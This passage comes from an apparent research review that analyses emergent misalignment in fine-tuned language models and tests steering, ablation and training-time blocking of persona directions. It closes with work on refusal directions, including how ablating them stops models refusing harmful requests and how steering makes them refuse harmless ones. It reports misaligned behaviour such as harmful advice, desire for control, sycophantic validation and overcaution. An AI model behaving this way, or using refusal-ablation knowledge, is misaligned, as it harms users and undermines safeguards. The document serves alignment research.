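That is a reasonable reading, but the asymmetry could also come from redundancy. Many of the restoring latents concern answering questions or giving advice, so the others may keep the model helpful when one is suppressed. Losing all of them at once might still cause misalignment, which OpenAI could test by steering the original model away from several together. The list also includes latents for sad news, official announcements and formal documents. Pushing a model towards the tone of an official announcement would probably make it less likely to talk like a villain, regardless of what caused that behaviour.

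Steering with an honesty direction gives a similar result. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty, with a vector taken from the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The same methods raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively, above the original model's 56.3%. Both methods removed less than half of the misalignment. If lost honesty had been the whole problem, raising honesty above its original level should have removed more.

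### Why several different fixes can work

One possible reason is that the latents' directions overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the ten directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, though not identical. Part of a sarcasm latent's effect could therefore come from its overlap with the toxic persona latent, or the reverse.

Alternatively, several latents may contribute to each misaligned answer, and weakening any one of them may be enough to prevent it. The latents can also affect one another through the text, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. If steering makes the opening sentence milder, the other latents may activate less in the rest of the answer. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by holding the toxic persona latent at its usual level while steering along a sarcasm latent.

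Behaviour profiles help more in choosing between labels than a single misalignment score does. Wang and colleagues scored several kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that steering with different latents produced different mixtures of them. They also found that models fine-tuned on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those fine-tuned on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice.

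No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of any single latent, which counts against every diagnosis that blames one latent for the whole failure. But some parts of the profiles do fit particular latents. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The "sarcasm in fiction" latent, which most readily produces such answers when steered, was also more active in the first group. This is a correlation, based on one training run per dataset. A stronger test would be to suppress "sarcasm in fiction" in a model from that group and check whether the satire disappears while the illegal recommendations remain.

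### Activity compared with influence

The search began with the latents whose activity had changed most, but a large change in activity may have little effect on the answer. Fine-tuning on medical advice may strengthen latents for medical vocabulary or answer layout, and these can change a lot without making the answer more harmful. A small change can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it, so a search that keeps only the largest changes may miss the most important cause.

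Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a search that takes sensitivity into account. They collected 35 pairs of answers from a single model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Each pair contained an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each latent, they asked how much less probable the misaligned answer would become if the activation's component along that latent's direction were returned to its average value.

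Answering this exactly would require a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used an approximation instead:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes, and a lower loss means the answer is more probable. The first factor measures how much the latent's level affects the loss, and the second measures how far the latent is above its usual level. They averaged δ over the tokens of the prompt and subtracted the value for the aligned answer from the value for the misaligned one.

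Suppose one latent is 6 units above its average and the loss falls by 0.01 per unit, while another is only 1 unit above its average but the loss falls by 0.2 per unit. Ranking by activity puts the first latent higher, at 6 against 1. Attribution multiplies each latent's distance from its average by the fall in loss per unit, which puts the second higher, at 0.2 against 0.06. This approximation assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the current value and the average, and it can be badly wrong where the slope changes sharply.

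Because of this weakness, Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the results by steering. They compared the 100 latents with the highest attribution to the 100 with the largest difference in activity between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More latents in the first group could steer the misaligned model away from misalignment or an aligned model towards it, and their average effect was larger. Many of them also had effects outside the typical range for random latents.

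They then applied the method to a different failure, a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. The same latent had the highest attribution in both cases. Steering an aligned model towards it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent in either set of 100. It is most active on heated political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative". So a better search for influential latents put one with another new label at the top of the list. This latent is also unlikely to fully explain emergent misalignment, since something else must determine whether a model becomes malicious or merely agrees too readily.

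### Persona features in open-weight models

Vetter and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4o results carry over to smaller models with public weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B). They compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good answers in the same subject (medicine, law or computer security), so that changes due to the subject would largely cancel out. For each model, they chose about 30 latents whose descriptions seemed relevant from those that had changed most. About a fifth of these induced misalignment in an aligned model. How much a latent's activity had changed did not predict how well it induced misalignment, which is consistent with the case for attribution.

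As a control, they steered each model with 50 random latents from the same pool of strongly changed latents. This is a stricter control than random directions because fine-tuning had changed these latents too. In the three models with reported averages, the random latents produced misalignment rates between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the selected latents.

That control measured only induction. In the suppression results, how strongly a latent can cause misalignment does not match how well removing it reduces misalignment. The table gives four latents from the two Gemma models. Each suppression figure is the lowest misalignment rate across the steering strengths that kept answers acceptably coherent.

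| Latent | Misalignment it induces in an aligned model | Medical model, before and after suppression | Legal model | Security model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% → 5.4% | 25.4% → 16.3% | 27.1% → 6.3% |
| Gemma 3: AI colonisation | 4.4% | 35.0% → 4.2% | 25.4% → 8.8% | 27.1% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2: prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% → 11.7% | 16.7% → 14.6% | 18.8% → 9.6% |
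| Gemma 2: megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9% | 27.5% → 0.4% | 16.7% → 0.4% | 18.8% → 0.8% |

The two Gemma 2 latents, "megalomaniacal declarations" and gender moralising, induce misalignment about equally well, but only steering away from the first nearly eliminates it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a latent induces misalignment by the same mechanism that drives the misaligned model. On this view, gender moralising can make Gemma 2 misaligned, but it is mostly not how the fine-tuned models became misaligned. Testing only whether each latent induces misalignment would not have revealed this difference.

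The AI colonisation latent is harder to explain. It barely induces misalignment, but suppressing it reduces misalignment about as much as suppressing the jailbreak persona does, and more in the legal model. The latent responds to science fiction about artificial intelligence, space colonies and dystopias. The eight test questions are the standard ones, and a question about ruling the world is likely to prompt a dystopian answer. Steering away from the latent may remove the usual subject matter of misaligned answers to these questions without changing whatever makes the model malicious.

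As in GPT-4o, steering towards latents that had weakened during fine-tuning suppressed misalignment just as well. In the medical models, steering towards a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut Llama's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, and steering towards one for "polite uncertainty markers" cut Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. Few people would conclude that Gemma 2 became misaligned because it lacked polite hedging. Suppression figures for random latents would show how easily steering in an arbitrary direction can lower the rate.

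In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) used ablation, which tests dependence on a feature more directly than steering does. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice, picked ten relevant latents in each, and set them to zero in one layer. Misalignment fell substantially but not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent. Either the remaining misalignment depends on other latents, or later layers restore part of what the ablation removed.

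In Llama, the same ten latents also became stronger after training on *good* medical advice, though less than after bad advice. Arditi and Chen found this confusing and suggested, with very low confidence, that the original chat model suppresses such latents so heavily that any fine-tuning strengthens them slightly. If that is right, fine-tuning in general causes part of the increase, and only the additional increase after bad advice can help explain emergent misalignment.

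### Fixes that carry over to other models

A fix may work only because of some accident in one training run. Testing it on a model that wasn't used to find it guards against this, just as held-out prompts guard against luck with one set of prompts. Soligo and colleagues did this in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team computed a direction from the average difference between a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Steering an aligned model along this direction caused misalignment, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

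This is good evidence that fine-tuning on different bad examples leads to something similar inside the models, but weaker evidence of what they share. A difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones, including tone and subject matter. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so the general direction may be a blend of several.

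Applying a fix to a different family of models is a harder test, but success there can mislead. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured "code spillover", a side effect in which misaligned models produce code on unrelated tasks. Directions from one model family substantially reduced spillover in another in 6 of 12 pairings. A direction from Gemma lowered it in Qwen from 70 of 115 cases to 27, and one from Qwen lowered it in Llama from 79 to 33. But these transferred directions failed every test of whether they outperformed control directions. Directions taken from the model under test outperformed the controls in three of four families. Without the controls, the large reductions would have looked like proof that the families share a mechanism.

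### Replacing attention heads

A direction describes where the activation ends up, but not which parts of the network moved it there. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those parts among the attention heads of three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous extreme sports advice.

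For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then transplanted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model, and measured how much this turned the original's activation at layer 23 towards that direction. They ranked 368 heads by this effect and kept the top five for each copy. Three heads appeared in all three lists.

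The fix was the reverse transplant. While a fine-tuned copy wrote an answer, the researchers ran the original model on the same text and replaced the copy's output at the five selected heads with the original's. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads per copy, each matching the selected set's number of heads in every layer.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no fix | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | Selected minus random, percentage points (95% interval) |
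|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |

In all three copies, replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets, and the answers did not become less coherent. Replacement also avoids a problem with ablation, because it sets each head's output to what the original model would have computed instead of to an arbitrary zero. The selected heads account for roughly three quarters of the misalignment on these prompts in the financial and sports copies, and about two fifths in the medical copy, where random replacement also had some effect.

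The evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest. Every rate comes from 16 answers to each of nine prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Haseeb and Tahir allowed for this by resampling whole prompts, but nine is a small number to resample from. The nine prompts also seem to elicit more misalignment than usual, since the same copies had lower rates (26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%) on a larger set of 168 prompts. For each copy, none of the ten random sets matched the selected one, but the 95% upper limit on how often a random set would do so is still 26%.

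The intervention may also have been smaller for the random heads. If fine-tuning hardly changed a head, replacing its output with the original model's does almost nothing. The researchers selected heads for their large effect on the direction, so fine-tuning had probably changed those heads more than most. Random heads whose outputs had changed by a similar amount would be a fairer comparison.

### Support for the three claims

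These tests mainly support the claim about expression. Ablating ten latents and restoring five heads both reduced misalignment, so the failure in the finished models depends partly on these components. The dependence is seldom complete. For example, ablating Nadaf's persona subspace after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by only about a third.

The evidence for the claim about formation is weaker. Restoring heads comes closest to testing it, because the original and fine-tuned models differ only through training. But a head's output can change because earlier layers now send it different input, so Haseeb and Tahir could not tell which weight changes were responsible. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona latent, its loss fell on every wrong-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct one. Strengthening the latent could therefore lower the loss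 during training on wrong advice. Other changes could have lowered it too, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from this one.

Successful steering does little to support the claim about what the latent means, because fixes labelled toxicity, sarcasm, honesty and polite uncertainty all work to some degree. The best evidence for the persona label comes from two other findings. Wang and colleagues found that the latent's peak activity separates jailbreaks that assign the model a persona from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" persona in their written reasoning after training that rewarded wrong answers. These findings make it fairly likely that the latent is related to playing a transgressive character, but they don't show that the character makes the fine-tuned models misbehave.

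## Blocking emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

To test whether the misalignment formed through a suspected mechanism, researchers can repeat the training with that mechanism blocked, then remove the block and measure how the new model behaves. The new model should be less misaligned than the original if training relied on the mechanism, and about as misaligned if training would have produced the same failure without it.

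Lifting the block before the test is essential. Otherwise, the model might behave well only because the block suppresses the failure while the model writes, an effect that experiments on finished models can already show. With the block gone, any improvement must come from the weights.

The test can still give a false negative or a false positive. When one mechanism is blocked, the model may develop the failure through another, even though ordinary training does use the blocked one. Or the block may prevent the model from learning much at all, in which case the absence of misalignment is weak evidence about its cause. Researchers therefore need a matched random control and a measure of whether the model still learned the narrow task.

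### Ablating directions while the model trains

Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, concept-ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. According to Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (2026), the researcher first finds directions with an SAE or with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The researcher then ablates them throughout fine-tuning and evaluates the model without the ablation. With PCA directions, this reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised for programming, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Nadaf points out that the directions come from comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one that is already misaligned, so the failure has to happen once before anyone can use the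 method to prevent it.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. They used a single "persona direction", the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and ablated it in a band of late layers while training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code. Without ablation, 4.75% of the model's answers were misaligned. Ablating the persona direction reduced this to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model trained with the persona direction ablated still wrote insecure code nearly as often as the control (8.0% versus 10.4%).

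These percentages come from 800 answers per model, so they represent about 13 misaligned answers and about 35. That gap is too large to be sampling noise in the answers alone. But each figure comes from a single training run, and runs can differ considerably. In another of Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code runs, with no ablation, only one of 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned. They would need several runs with and without the ablation to show that it caused the whole reduction.

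They explain the effect by proposing that training can lower the loss easily by strengthening the persona direction. Before fine-tuning, they pushed the model's activations slightly along this direction and measured how the loss on the training data changed. On insecure code, the loss fell at a rate of 0.52 per unit, compared with almost zero for a random direction, so strengthening the persona makes the insecure answers more probable. But the loss also fell on secure code, at a rate of 0.37. Most of the reduction therefore doesn't depend on the code being insecure, and only the remaining 0.15 can help explain why insecure code in particular causes misalignment.

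The shortcut explanation also predicts that a model with more freedom to change its weights will rely less on the persona. In single runs on the 32B model, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, gave 0.34% on the same data. Misalignment stayed below 1% at every checkpoint of the full run, so the model did not become misaligned and then recover. By the end of that run, pushing the activations along the persona direction hardly changed the loss.

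A claim about how misalignment forms may therefore hold for one training method and fail for another, even with the same data and starting weights. It may also depend on the model. Adapters of every rank left the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 at about 2% misalignment or less, and Wang and colleagues did get broad misalignment from full fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code.

### Adding or subtracting a direction during training

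Steering during training can have the opposite effect from steering a finished model. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from an average of 24.2% without steering to 49.7%, with an increase of 23 to 27 percentage points in each of three training runs. Steering along random vectors of the same length produced rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

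In 2025, Chen and colleagues used the opposite treatment, which they called preventative steering. They added the direction for an unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, and the model acquired less of that trait.

Both results make sense if training adjusts the weights to offset the steering. Suppose an activation initially extends 1 unit along the unwanted direction, and the training answers are most probable when the later layers receive a value of 5. For simplicity, suppose also that training can change only this value.

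| Treatment during training | Value later layers receive at first | Value they receive after training | Model's own value once the treatment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Subtract 4 | −3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ablate the direction | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the researcher adds 4, the later layers already receive the value that fits the training data, so the model has nothing to learn. When the researcher subtracts 4, the model has to raise its own value to 9 to compensate, and the excess remains in the weights after the steering stops.

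Ablation works differently because the model cannot offset it. In the notation used earlier, ablation replaces h with h′ = (I − rrᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is (I − rrᵀ)g, which has no component along r. The loss therefore does not train those layers to strengthen or weaken the direction. Steering only adds a constant, so the gradient's component along r still reaches the earlier layers, and the model can still learn to move along the direction.

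Ablation tests whether fine-tuning can produce misalignment without the persona direction. Addition tests whether the training data creates pressure to acquire what the direction represents. Because addition removes that pressure, it could prevent misalignment even if several other mechanisms could also produce it. Subtraction tests for the same pressure by increasing it. If fine-tuning produces misalignment through the persona direction, ablation and addition should both reduce misalignment, and subtraction should increase it.

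So the rise to 49.7% is evidence for the diagnosis, even though the treatment made the model worse. Drake and Eberstadt also read it this way, because random vectors of equal length did not have the effect. But their practical conclusion goes further than the experiment. They say that removing the persona direction during training works for insecure code, where the training examples never mention harm, and can backfire for bad medical advice, which is openly harmful.

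The two experiments behind this conclusion used different methods and models as well as different data. One ablated the direction while training an adapter on a 32B model, and the other subtracted it while fully fine-tuning a 7B model. The example above shows that subtraction can backfire where ablation does not, regardless of the data. Nadaf also ablated a persona subspace while training on openly harmful financial advice, and misalignment disappeared. Ablating the direction during the 7B medical run would show whether the data or the operation caused the different results.

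The same reasoning applies to an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model *towards* the persona while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. The model was no more misaligned than with random steering. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction during training isn't enough to install the misbehaviour. But preventative steering also adds the direction during training, and does so to stop a model from acquiring a trait. A null result is therefore expected if the offsetting explanation is right, and it provides little evidence about whether the persona direction can help misalignment form.

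### Penalising selected latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a gentler form of blocking. They penalised the model for strengthening a mechanism beyond its original level, rather than removing the mechanism. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an SAE at layer 20 of 32.

They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice until it was misaligned. They compared its latents with those of the original model on the 44 prompts from Wang and colleagues, and kept the latents that had strengthened or weakened the most. They tested each candidate by steering the original model with it to see whether it induced misalignment, and by steering the misaligned copy the other way to see whether that repaired it. They ranked the latents by the sum of the two effects. For the best candidates, they repeated the test at several strengths and used the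 highest strength that kept incoherent answers within a fixed limit. The final set had 20 latents.

They then returned to the original model and fine-tuned it again with a new loss:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × penalty

For a latent that had strengthened in the misaligned copy, the penalty at each token of the answer is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 2 and z rises to 5, the penalty is 9. If z falls to 1, the penalty is zero, which is why the researchers call it one-sided. For latents that had weakened, the signs are reversed and only a further drop costs anything. The multiplier λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with learning the task.

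After ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice, 40% of answers to held-out prompts were misaligned. With λ at 1,000 the rate was 21%, and at 100,000 it was 2.8%, though 12% of answers were incoherent at that setting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also applied the 20 latents from the financial model to training in six domains, including bad legal advice and code with vulnerabilities. At a λ of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers increased by 2.72 percentage points, and success at the narrow task of giving bad advice or writing vulnerable code fell by about 4% of its original level.

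Misalignment fell further on the 44 prompts used for selection, as expected if the selection was partly fitted to them. The effect transferred to other domains, which rules out an explanation specific to financial advice. The whole procedure gave similar results when repeated on a smaller Llama and on Qwen2.5-7B, with new latents for each.

The controls support the choice of latents. Penalising random latents, or those whose activity had changed most, prevented only part of the misalignment or none of it. But if fine-tuning would never have strengthened a random latent, a one-sided penalty on it stays at zero and doesn't constrain training. The latents that had changed most are a better control, because penalising them does restrict what the model can learn.

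Another comparison kept the same 20 latents but shuffled their signs, which meant the penalty targeted the wrong direction for some of them. This weakened the effect, so the penalty doesn't work merely by holding these latents near their original values.

The penalty also doesn't directly constrain the weights in layers 21 to 32, because it applies at layer 20. Those weights learn from the bad advice alone. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze these later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no additional incoherence. In the original set-up, changes in the later layers had probably bypassed some of the constraint.

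Together, these results are good evidence that strengthening or weakening the selected latents contributes to misalignment during a single pass through the data. They do not show that misalignment can form only in this way, and it gradually returned when training continued for longer. The results also give little evidence about what the latents represent, since the selection relied only on each latent's effect on the model's behaviour.

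### A subspace chosen before fine-tuning

Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the method didn't require a misaligned model. The model answered a set of questions under a neutral instruction. It then processed each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer's text was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer rather than the content of the answer. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

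Unlike Wang and colleagues, who named their latent after finding it, Nadaf decided what the subspace should represent and then tested whether misalignment depended on it. This order helps support the claim about what the subspace means. The instructions still differ in several ways at once, since a reckless writer is also less helpful. Nadaf built comparable subspaces for writing style and topic, and found that about 82% of a combined persona subspace lay outside the style subspace and about 90% lay outside the topic subspace.

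Nadaf measured the drop from 27.7% misaligned answers to 0.0% across three training runs, using 2,100 answers collected after lifting the ablation. The answers also became more coherent, so the drop isn't a result of the model producing nonsense. The ablation did not simply slow the failure down, because ordinary fine-tuning had already produced 30.0% misaligned answers a quarter of the way through training, while the model with the ablation gave none then or at any later checkpoint. With advice on extreme sports, misalignment also fell to 0.0%, from 25.9%.

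The persona subspace overlaps considerably with a direction that other researchers have linked to the model's ordinary assistant character (average cosine 0.565). Ablating the subspace might therefore have changed the model's general behavior as an assistant. To check, Nadaf removed the overlapping part from the subspace and repeated the training, ablating only what was left. Misalignment was again 0.0%, so ablating the overlapping part is not necessary for the effect. However, the check covers only this direction, and the rest of the subspace may have other general uses.

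A more serious gap is that the experiment lacks what Nadaf calls a usage-matched control, which would ablate a subspace that carries as much of the activations as the persona subspace does. Ablating the random subspace left misalignment at 27.5%, but that subspace carried far less of the activations, so ablating it removed almost nothing. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation and also notes that all three control runs used the same random subspace.

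The style and topic subspaces would have been convenient controls, since they came from the same procedure and had the same number of dimensions. If ablating the style subspace throughout training had left misalignment near 27%, it would be much harder to attribute the original result to removing something the model uses heavily. This control is especially important because the ablated model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice.

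### Injecting the subspace and filtering the gradient

Nadaf also added the subspace's main direction to the original model's activations while it generated answers, without fine-tuning. The added vector's length at each layer was a fraction of that layer's typical activation length.

| Strength | Misaligned, persona direction | Coherent, persona direction | Misaligned, random vector | Coherent, random vector |
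|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

At a strength of 0.30, the injected model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. At 0.50, almost all of the injected model's answers were too incoherent to count, so the drop in measured misalignment does not mean that the model recovered.

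The last row also shows that the two vectors, though equal in length, disturbed the model by very different amounts. The conclusion still holds when we account for this. At 0.50, the random vector damaged coherence more than the persona direction did at 0.30, but it produced only 1.6% misaligned answers, compared with 45.4% for the persona direction.

Injecting the direction shows that it can cause misaligned behaviour in a model that never had the bad training, but not that training produces misalignment this way. Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar test and found a much smaller effect. They took a direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another version that shared only the original pretraining. On average, 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

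Nadaf's last variation came closer to the details of how training changes the model. Instead of ablating the subspace from the activations, Nadaf filtered the weight updates. The filter applied to the matrices that write into the residual stream, and it stopped them from learning to write anything new along the subspace. It had no effect. Misalignment was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. (This experiment trained fewer of the model's matrices than the ablation experiment, so each result needs comparing with its own control.)

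This result is compatible with the ablation result because the two experiments block different things. Ablation makes the persona subspace unavailable to later layers, while the filter only prevents the trained matrices from writing to it directly. Those matrices can still write in other directions, which existing weights in later layers may convert into activity along the subspace. On this reading, training mostly uses an existing mechanism and doesn't need to build new direct connections into it.

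Nadaf also tried the reverse filter, which allowed the trained matrices to change only along the subspace. With this filter, 11.5% of the model's answers were still misaligned. Writing directly to the subspace can therefore contribute to the failure, though the failure can also occur without it.

### Prevention compared with later removal

Ablating Nadaf's subspace throughout training prevented all the measured misalignment. Ablating it from a model that was already misaligned lowered the rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%, a 36% reduction (95% interval 17% to 52%), while ablating a random subspace gave a rate of 28.2%. Removing the subspace after training therefore had a real effect, but if the subspace fully explained the misalignment that ordinary training produces, removing it should have eliminated the rest.

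One explanation is that training first produces the behaviour through the persona subspace and then spreads it to other parts of the model. When the subspace is active, later layers also receive many other features, and they may learn to give harmful answers in response to those too. Ablating the subspace after training would leave these other connections in place, while ablating it from the start would prevent them from developing. The subspace would then be necessary for the failure to develop but only partly responsible for it in the finished model.

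Alternatively, the failure may still depend almost entirely on the persona, and the later ablation may be too weak to remove it. Nadaf intervened at only three of 48 layers, and a model that has learned to use the persona may restore it between those layers. Training under the ablation would not have taught the model to do this. Nadaf's data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence that the strength of the ablation matters. They fully fine-tuned a 32B model on bad medical advice, then ablated the persona direction from the finished model. Ablating it in the most effective band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% without making the answers less coherent, while ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%. Ablating the persona direction in every layer reduced the rate to 3.1%, so more of the failure depended on the direction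 than the first ablation had shown. But coherence also fell, and because incoherent answers count as not misaligned, part of the extra reduction may come from damage to the model.

A direction that the same researchers had taken from a model trained on insecure code did not remove the medical misalignment. The two failures look similar in the models' behavior, but the medical one evidently depends on something that the insecure-code direction doesn't capture.

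A third possibility is that the ablation prevented so much misalignment because it stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all. The model would then have had nothing to generalise to other subjects, and the difference between 100% and 36% would exaggerate the subspace's specific role. This objection applies less to BLOCK-EM, whose models still gave bad advice within the training domain. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with steering a model away from misalignment after fine-tuning, and BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment for the same success at the narrow task. The two methods differ in kind as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting early.

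If blocking a mechanism in a finished model fails to remove misalignment, the mechanism may therefore still have helped create it. Preventing misalignment by blocking the mechanism during fine-tuning also doesn't establish how much the finished model depends on that mechanism. A researcher could test whether other mechanisms produce the remaining misalignment in Nadaf's model by extending the ablation to more layers, one at a time, while checking that the answers stay coherent. If misalignment levelled off well above zero, other mechanisms would have to be producing what remained.

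## Removing and restoring refusal

Research on lost refusal began with models whose refusal was intact. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal. They tested 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they selected one direction based on how it affected refusal on a set of validation prompts. Ablating this direction suppressed refusal on 100 separate harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

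Because removal and induction both worked, refusal in these models very probably depends on the direction. But Arditi and colleagues compared both results only with the unmodified models, and had chosen each direction because it controlled refusal. Success on separate test prompts doesn't show that no other direction has this effect.

The results also don't explain how any particular model lost refusal, since all 13 still had it. Ablating the direction stops a model from refusing, but fine-tuning may do so in another way. A later repair is also less informative because adding the direction can cause refusal even in a healthy model. If it makes a healthy model refuse to talk about yoga, it will probably make a fine-tuned model refuse too, whatever the fine-tuning changed. Suppose the diagnosis has a prior probability of 0.3, and the repair works with probability 0.9 if the diagnosis is true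 and 0.8 if it is false. A successful repair then raises the probability of the diagnosis to only 0.33.

A model can lose refusal in several other ways. *RefusalGuard* (2026) considers three: harmful prompts may activate the refusal-related directions less strongly, the directions themselves may change, or learning the new task may interfere with them. The failure can also occur later in the process. In *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), models fine-tuned on harmful data struggled to complete a refusal safely even when researchers supplied its opening words.

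### Several directions with a shared part

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. For example, a question may be too vague to answer or may assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for harmful or inappropriate requests were more similar to one another than to directions for vague or impossible ones.

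Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

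Ablation gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues measured the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing. Ablating a single category's direction gave at most 14.1% in Gemma and between 0.9% and 73.5% in Qwen-7B, depending on the category. Ablating a direction computed from prompts in all 11 categories gave 81.1% in Gemma, 87.1% in Qwen and 69.5% in Llama-3-8B.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each category's direction combines a part common to all categories with a part of its own, the separate parts are perpendicular to one another, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the common part. Steering one unit along any of them moves the activation 0.71 units along the common part, so all of them promote refusal. Ablating a single direction removes only half of an activation that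 lies along the common part. Averaging all 11 directions shrinks the separate parts and raises the cosine with the common part to 0.96, so ablating the average removes about 92% of that activation.

A one-direction fix can therefore succeed even though refusal has several components, because it acts on the part they share. Its success doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged that part. If a model had lost only its tendency to decline requests for legal advice, strengthening the shared part might still make it decline them. If the wording of the restored refusals differs noticeably from that of the original model's refusals of the same requests, the fix has probably replaced one kind of refusal with another.

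The shared part could come from how researchers collect prompts, since harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets also differ in style. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reduces this problem by using pairs of prompts that share a template. For example, both prompts in one pair ask who wrote a certain novel, but the novel is real in one and invented in the other. Even with these matched pairs, steering along the direction for one cause of abstention (ambiguity, missing knowledge or harm) also affected abstention for the other two.

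Other work further complicates the 2024 account. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing. A fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests may therefore have stopped recognising harm or stopped acting on that recognition, and adding the refusal direction could hide either fault.

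### Constraining the direction during fine-tuning

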